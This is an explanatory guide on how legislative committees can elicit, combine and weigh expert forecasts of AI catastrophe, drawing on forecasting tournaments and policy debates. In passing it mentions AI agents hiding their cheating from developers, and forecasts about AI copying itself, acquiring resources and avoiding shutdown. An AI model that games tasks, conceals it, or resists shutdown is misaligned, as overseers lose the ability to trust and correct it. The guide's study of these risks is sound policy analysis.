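| Three weeks before | Staff write the five questions and try them on two outsiders, who think aloud as they answer |
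| One week before | The experts receive the questionnaire |
| Three days before | They return their answers, with a short paragraph of reasons for each |
| One day before | A clerk removes the names, plots the answers and sends everyone the chart and the reasons |
| The day itself | The two-hour session |
| Two days after | Deadline for experts to correct their revised answers |

The questionnaire should take about 45 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so that length is reasonable to ask of busy people. The covering letter should ask experts to give their own view rather than their employer's, and not to compare answers beforehand. It should also say who will see their names. Staff need to check whether the law could force them to release the names, because the committee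 shouldn't promise anonymity it can't guarantee.

In a group of only eight, experts may recognise a colleague's style or favourite argument. The clerk should therefore paraphrase the reasons, and can ask the experts to approve the new wording.

| Minutes | Part of the session |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The chair shows the spread of answers and explains the rules |
| 10–20 | Experts say how they understood the questions |
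| 20–60 | Reasons for high and low answers to question 2 |
| 60–95 | What the proposed law would change (question 5) |
| 95–105 | What events in the next year would change the experts' minds |
| 105–115 | Experts write down their revised answers privately |
| 115–120 | The chair explains what the committee will publish |

The discussion lasts 95 minutes. If committee members speak for a third of it, each expert has about eight minutes to add to the written reasons that everybody has already read. No time is set aside for questions 3 and 4. If the answers to one of them vary more than the answers to question 2, the chair should discuss that question instead of question 2.

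The chair can ask one expert to make the best case for a low answer and another to make the best case for a high one, regardless of their own answers. This lets experts explain a view without revealing whether they hold it. Members shouldn't ask anyone for a number during the discussion. The session can be public because the experts give all their numbers in writing.

Suppose that the first answers to question 2 are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. In the first 20 minutes, the group learns that the expert who wrote 40% counted futures in which AI takes over and most people survive. Those belong under question 4, so this expert later writes 15%. The expert who wrote 0.1% had assumed that developers would notice any dangerous behaviour at once, and moves to 0.5% after hearing how OpenAI's agents spent days trying to hide their cheating. The other six don't change their answers.

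Before the session, the highest answer was 400 times the lowest. Afterwards, it was 40 times the lowest. Part of the original gap came from a misreading and part from a fact that one expert didn't know. The experts still disagree widely, but the committee now has their reasons in writing. The revised form should ask anyone who changed an answer to explain why in one sentence. If someone moves from 20% to 5% and writes only "persuaded by the discussion", staff should ask which argument persuaded them.

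The clerk should keep the list that matches names to answers, under whatever protection the committee promised. Without the list, nobody will be able to tell in January 2028 which experts gave the better answers to question 1.

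## Reading and combining the answers

Staff will want to compare the experts' answers and perhaps combine them into a single figure. That figure is easy to quote, but it may depend heavily on how the answers are combined and which experts were invited.

### Checking that the numbers are comparable

Staff should write the event, the date and any conditions next to each number before comparing the numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances that AI would cause two outcomes by 2100 that are easy to confuse: human extinction, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians.

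| Median answer for 2100 | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times theirs for extinction. A journalist who compared the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe would wrongly conclude that the groups almost agreed.

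Staff can sometimes roughly compare experts' answers to different questions. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so an expert who gives extinction a 3% chance must give catastrophe at least a 3% chance by the same date. An expert who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 20% chance of disaster if that happens, must put the overall chance of disaster at 10% or more. If an expert's answers break one of these rules, staff should call and ask, because the expert has probably misread a question.

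Some forecasts differ by more than question wording alone can explain. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the tournament's superforecasters clearly disagreed with Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, but that it would be hard to work out by how much because the two groups had answered different questions. A committee in that position can report that two experts disagree without claiming that one is ten times as worried as the other.

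### Three ways to average

Suppose ten experts answer the same well-written question about extinction, and their answers are 0%, 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%.

The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, *n*:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = 178.1% ÷ 10 ≈ 17.8%

The **median** is the middle answer when staff sort them from lowest to highest. With an even number of experts, it is halfway between the two middle answers:

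median = (2% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 3.5%

The **geometric mean of odds** takes more work. Staff first turn each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. They then multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root and turn the result back into a probability:

odds: o = p ÷ (1 − p)

combined odds: G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = G ÷ (1 + G)

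If two experts say 10% and 1%, their odds are 1/9 and 1/99. The product of these odds is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30, which gives a combined probability of about 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

The formula doesn't work for the panel of ten because two experts answered 0%. Odds of zero make the whole product zero whatever the other eight answered, and the usual way of calculating it, with logarithms, gives no result. Staff therefore have to replace the zeros. Replacing them with 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, gives a combined probability of about 2.2%, while 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, gives about 0.9%. Because this choice can more than halve the panel's estimate, it is much better to ask the two experts what they meant.

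The table shows how each average responds to changes in the panel. The last two rows leave out some of the experts.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, with zero as 0.01% | 17.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| All ten, with zero as 0.0001% | 17.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Without the two who said 0% | 22.3% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Without the one who said 90%, with zero as 0.01% | 9.8% | 2% | 1.1% |

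### Which average suits which purpose

The mean suits a senator who thinks one of the ten experts is right but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one in ten chance of being right, so the senator's own probability should be 17.8%. The mean is also the natural choice for estimating expected losses, such as the average number of deaths across all possible futures.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives another reason to use the mean, which is that the combined probabilities still add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%, while the mean gives each a third. Staff could scale the 32.5% up to a third, but the estimate for one outcome would then depend on whether the committee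 had also asked about the others.

But one high answer can dominate the mean. A reader who disagreed with the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like an excellent investment. In the panel of ten, the two highest answers contribute 14 of the mean's 17.8 percentage points. Staff can't look up the odds of extinction as they could a lottery's, so they can't easily tell whether the expert who said 90% is careless or has noticed something the others missed.

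The median is better for describing what the panel thinks, because half the answers are above it and half below, no matter how far away they are. If the expert who said 90% had said 6% instead, the median would still be 3.5%.

The geometric mean of odds has been more accurate than the mean or the median on questions whose answers researchers could check. Ville Satopää and colleagues found this in 2014 when they tested several rules on forecasts that about 1,300 people had made on 69 questions about world politics. The three methods ranked in the same order on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, but the differences were small. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's accuracy more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did. Staff should therefore date every answer, and ask the experts again if several months have passed.

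The geometric mean of odds therefore works well for a question like whether an AI model will copy itself outside its developer's control before 2028, but poorly for extinction, where the result depends too much on tiny probabilities that nobody can check.

None of these averages works well when experts have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts each start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each then finds a different reason for doubt, strong enough to lower the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. Someone who knew both reasons would lower the odds to 1 to 9, or 10%, but all three averages would still give 25%. Discussion helps because the experts can share their reasons and then answer again.

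For a public report on the risk of extinction, a committee should normally use the median, and add the mean if someone needs to calculate expected losses. It should choose which figure to use before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, members could use the same ten experts' answers to quote 0.9% if they want to play down the risk or 17.8% if they want to stress it.

### Reporting the spread

Ten experts who all answered 17.8% would have the same mean as the invented panel, but a legislator should react differently to the two groups. The first group agrees that the risk is serious, while in the invented panel four experts put it at 1% or less and four put it at 10% or more. The committee could state those counts in its report, and readers would learn more from them than from any of the averages. It could also print all ten answers or, with hundreds of experts, give the range that contains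 the middle half of the answers.

An expert's own uncertainty matters too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A chart of best estimates alone would leave out that uncertainty. If the questionnaire asked for the lowest and highest plausible figures, staff can show the range as a line through each best estimate.

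### Eight weeks of argument

A committee may find that experts who disagree this much don't converge, even after long discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

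Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that the tournament had lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. So in April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

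The participants argued on a private online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk up to 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

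Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over billions of people would not count unless it also kept the economy below that threshold.

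| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but only partly because of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited what sounds like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

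Researchers who work with opponents on other subjects change their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. But scientists can often settle part of a dispute with an experiment, which isn't possible for human extinction. A committee that brings experts together for two hours should expect to learn why they disagree rather than to see them agree.

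### What explained the gap

The two groups understood each other fairly well. In a survey at the end, the concerned participants could explain that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics could explain that AI is improving quickly, that nobody has solved the problem of controlling it and that developers have reasons to hurry. Some people still felt misunderstood, and someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But a failure to listen can't explain most of the gap between estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

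Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the questions whose answer would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

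Arithmetic partly explains that small figure. An expert's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who says 0.1% now therefore can't believe there is more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics can still change their minds a great deal after a surprise, but they can't expect to do so without contradicting their present estimate.

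Longer-term expectations explained much more. The gap between the groups shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about less extreme outcomes and a longer period.

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptics' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people's lives very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

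Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A question that ends in 2100 makes the sceptics seem much less worried about AI than they are. The last row of the table differs in both period and outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from timing alone.

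The groups also started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theory. A committee can bring out this disagreement by asking each expert which past events are most like the arrival of powerful AI. If one expert chooses nuclear power and another chooses the extinction of the mammoth, more discussion of safety tests probably won't lead them to agree.

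For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be rational, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something. It is another reason for staff to check which experts work together.

### How the guest list sets the average

Suppose an organiser invites 17 guests, as many as attended Schumer's eighth Insight Forum. Every concerned guest answers 20% and every sceptic answers 0.12%, the final medians of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration.

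| Guests | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 concerned, 5 sceptical | 14.2% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 9 concerned, 8 sceptical | 10.6% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 8 concerned, 9 sceptical | 9.5% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 5 concerned, 12 sceptical | 6.0% | 0.12% | 0.6% |

Between the first row and the last, the mean falls by more than half and the median by a factor of almost 170, although no guest's opinion changes. Many experts' views are public, so whoever chooses the guests can largely determine the result.

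The middle rows show a weakness of the median. When a panel is split between two groups with very different estimates, replacing a single guest can move the median from 20% to 0.12%. The mean barely changes, but it is about 10%, which none of the 17 guests believes.

Inviting equal numbers from each side makes the discussion fairer, but it doesn't make the average of their answers correct, since nobody knows whether the truth lies halfway between the two groups. The committee should report each group's answers separately and say how it chose the groups. If it wants to know what AI researchers in general believe, it needs to survey many of them, and even then some kinds of researchers may be more likely to reply than others.

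Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their strong disagreement with one another, so their own figures have the same limitation. The 20% does not represent AI safety researchers in general, nor does the 0.12% represent forecasters in general.

### Forecasters' track records

A committee could give more weight to experts who have been right before. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely an expert's probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 20% chance, about one in five should happen.

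The 2022 tournament produced enough forecasts to compare the two groups. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

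| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the questions aren't independent tests. Language models improved faster than almost everyone expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that would have done badly on all four. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed equally well across all 38 questions. They also didn't underestimate every technology, as they were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines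 to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answers. That is a good reason to combine answers on short-term questions, where the median can be checked against what happened.

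The institute's current panel has underestimated AI too. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, so this result is less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

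A stronger example comes from April and May 2026, when the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI had already made about four-fifths of the gain the panel expected by the end of the year.

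Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both somewhat raised their estimates of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far as the experts.

### Why a good record says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so an accurate forecaster was about as likely to be worried as an inaccurate one. This fits the doubt about Cooke's method, that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to judging how people and governments would handle a dangerous system.

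Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that, on some types of political question, experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation from past rates, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts. This is mildly encouraging, but the questions were about types of events that had happened many times before.

Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 2% and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%. If humanity survives the decade, the worried expert will have given that outcome a 98% chance and the sceptic 99.99%, so its survival would give a legislator almost no reason to trust one over the other.

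Staff can print each expert's forecasting record and any financial stake next to the expert's answer about extinction, but they shouldn't discard the answer because of a few bad forecasts or multiply it by a score. They can also use the record to test the expert's reasoning. If a low estimate depends on AI improving slowly, and the expert has repeatedly underestimated its progress, members should ask what the estimate would be if AI kept improving at its recent pace.

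## What a probability can settle in a legislative decision

Some of a committee's decisions would be the same across a wide range of expert probability estimates, and a short calculation can show which ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, however, think these estimates are no use for choosing between laws.

### The case against using the estimates

A company must obey a law against releasing its new model even if it doubts the forecast behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to them. They know of three ways to justify a forecast and think none works for extinction.

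Insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI risk, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

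Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No such theory connects the computing power of an AI model to the chance that people lose control of it.

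The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at or near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

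Narayanan and Kapoor also use a thought experiment to show why a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, only one event in 100 falls below 1%, and the two forecasters' scores on those events barely differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

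They suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That rule is fair in a debate about a ban, but a committee that wants the best estimate has to consider errors in both directions, including the reasons company staff have to give low numbers.

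### Replies and later statements

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of numbers by pointing out that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, she wants to know by how much. She also cites Metaculus forecasters who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators still ruled it out. Russia invaded 13 days later. But those forecasters could follow Russian troop movements and soon learned whether they were right, while people forecasting extinction have no comparable evidence to follow and no quick way to check their forecasts.

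Another of Hickman's examples is more helpful, partly because it contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely".

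*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise their credences as evidence arrives. On this view, legislators can't avoid probabilities, since voting against a law on extinction risk only makes sense if they think the risk is small or the law wouldn't reduce it enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to governments using probabilities that nobody can justify.

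A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is harder to answer. The reader asks how they can be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thinks those policies should also help if it is high.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor extended their objection to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a law restricts AI, or even be sure that the law makes a catastrophe less likely. They prefer measures that would help under almost any view of AI, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents.

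The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* leaves some room for restrictions, but calls for stronger justification when a measure responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of government. It acknowledges that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But it predicts that freely available models will catch up within months, so it favours putting more money into defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The essay is mainly about people misusing AI, and its case for better defences is weaker against a system that nobody can control.

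In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes a middle position. He asks the reader to imagine a die with three of its six sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank, so 33% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six sides (17%) definitely has a star, and as many as four (67%) might.

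An expert's estimate can hide the same kind of ignorance. Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% and one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% would both put the probability at 25%, because each assigns a quarter of their certainty to catastrophe. He suggests that legislators also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. If most experts report near-total ignorance, the committee has a good reason to fund research, though it must still decide what to do in the meantime.

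### A rule for deciding when to act

A standard cost-benefit rule is to pass a law if:

probability × share of the risk removed × harm > cost

The probability is the chance of catastrophe without the law. If this chance is 10% and the law would lower it to 9%, the law would remove a tenth of the risk.

Suppose a law would cost $100 billion once, and the catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States. American officials already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million per life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, the harm would be about $4,800 trillion.

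Dividing the cost by the other two quantities gives the probability at which the law breaks even. If the law removes a tenth of the risk:

$100 billion ÷ (0.1 × $4,828 trillion) ≈ 0.021%

The table compares the benefits at probabilities of 0.12% and 20%, the final median estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups that spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Expected benefit if the risk is 0.12% | Expected benefit if the risk is 20% |
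|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.021% | $580 billion | $97 trillion |
| A hundredth | 0.21% | $58 billion | $9.7 trillion |
| A thousandth | 2.1% | $5.8 billion | $970 billion |

The sceptics should support any $100 billion law that removes more than about 1.7% of the risk, and the concerned group any that removes more than about 0.01%. If the law removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth passing on either estimate, so the committee doesn't have to decide which group is right. If it removes only a thousandth, it is worth passing only if the risk is closer to the concerned group's estimate.

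The committee should therefore also ask experts how much the law would lower the risk. In Question 5 of the earlier questionnaire, experts give the probability with and without a law. An expert who answers 6% without the law and 5.7% with it thinks the law would remove a twentieth of the risk.

Experts can divide this question into parts. Suppose a law requires safety tests before release. If half the risk comes from developers the law covers, the tests catch 40% of dangerous models, and regulators successfully stop half of those, the law removes 10% of the risk:

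50% × 40% × 50% = 10%

If the tests catch only 4% of dangerous models, the law removes 1% of the risk, and the two groups disagree about whether to pass it. Evaluators can partly check the tests' detection rate by planting dangerous behaviour in models and counting how often the tests find it. Lawyers can judge which developers the law covers, and both can do this work without estimating the chance of extinction.

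A law may also increase the risk, for example by driving developers to a country with weaker rules. In that case, a higher probability of catastrophe is a stronger reason to reject the law.

### Three reasons for setting the number aside

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI told the New York City Council that 1%, 10% and 20% were all unacceptable, and Malo Bourgon took a similar view of double-digit odds at the Senate forum. Dwyer's three figures all lead to the same decision on a law that removes a tenth of the risk, but if the law removes only a thousandth, 1% is below the break-even point while 10% and 20% are above it.

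Calling a risk unacceptable also doesn't show which law to pass. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they know how to align it with human interests. His proposals ranged from a registry of advanced AI chips to an international coalition that would stop anyone from building such systems until scientists agreed it was safe. The registry would cost far less than the coalition, but would probably do little unless governments used it to enforce other rules. To choose between them, senators needed his estimate of how much each would reduce the risk.

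Stuart Russell objected that doom is a decision problem, and he is right that its probability depends on what people decide. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were certain that engineers would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Choosing between two options still requires a forecast of what happens under each, so Russell's point is a reason to ask for a probability under each option rather than to stop asking for probabilities.

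*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposed that developers prove their systems safe before release, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. Developers would then have to estimate the risk, but regulators would still have to decide how much proof is enough. Russell warned that nobody knows how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that AGI would stay safe, but regulators don't require absolute certainty for reactors or aircraft.

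In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar compared the risk from AGI with other unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole, and urged policymakers to be clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims. Physicists dismissed the accelerator risk because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so the comparison doesn't establish that a legislator should give its risk no number at all.

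In early 2025, astronomers estimated a chance of about 2% that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show it to be zero. The astronomers kept observing and ruled out the impact. Their estimate was much better founded than any for AI because it came from measurements of an orbit, but the case shows that a speculative risk can be worth estimating and investigating.

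### What the calculation leaves out

The $14.2 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. It doesn't mean that someone would accept $14.2 million to die, or that the country could pay $4,800 trillion, which is roughly 150 years of its economic output. Adding up individual lives also leaves out what people lose when everyone dies together, including their children's future and whatever they hoped would outlast them. These are good reasons not to treat the total as the value of humanity, but they matter less to the break-even test, because halving the $14.2 million raises the break-even probability only from 0.021% to 0.041% for the law that removes a tenth of the risk.

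The example also assumes that the law costs nothing after the first payment. Suppose it delays useful products and costs the economy $30 billion a year for 20 years. The total cost rises to $700 billion and the break-even probability to about 0.14%, so the sceptics would narrowly reject a law they supported before. But if the same law prevented $40 billion of ordinary cyberattacks each year, it would be worth passing even if the chance of extinction were zero. The measures Narayanan and Kapoor prefer are of this kind, and a committee should look for them first.

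The date of a catastrophe also matters, because economists usually give less weight to later harms. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a catastrophe in 50 years counts for less than a quarter as much as one today, which raises the original break-even probability from 0.021% to about 0.09%.

The most serious problem comes from counting people who haven't been born. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, each worth $14.2 million, the same $100 billion law breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 14 million. Nobody can tell whether an estimate that small is right. With enough future lives, any remote danger could justify almost any expense, and an opponent could use the same reasoning to block the law by citing a 1 in 14 million chance that it makes extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell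 justifies believing in God.

A committee can avoid the problem by counting only people alive today in the calculation and discussing future generations separately. That is a value judgement, and some people will think it leaves out most of what matters. But legislators can defend it openly, and the example shows that a law can pass the test without counting future generations.

### Tolerable risk in nuclear power and aviation

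Some regulators limit the risk itself instead of putting a price on it. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk of death from all other accidents combined. The commission also uses a guideline of at most one accident that seriously damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

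Reactors' operating history is a rough check on such figures. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would have produced about two such accidents. There have been at least five, counting one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

Aviation regulators based their limit on dangerous system failures on the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flying hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner, so each may happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

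Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both should fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. The method can go badly wrong when an assumption is false. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in its flight controls. Crews on two flights in 2018 and 2019 could not regain control, and 346 people died.

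Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses limits that are easier to compare with estimates for AI. It generally treats an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

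The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000 a year when spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, and the concerned group's 20% is about 1 in 350, nearly 30 times the British limit. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in one would be the same. Even the sceptics' median is therefore too high to be broadly acceptable, and AI developers would have to keep reducing the risk wherever the cost was reasonable. Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, so a limit designed for individual deaths is probably too lenient here.

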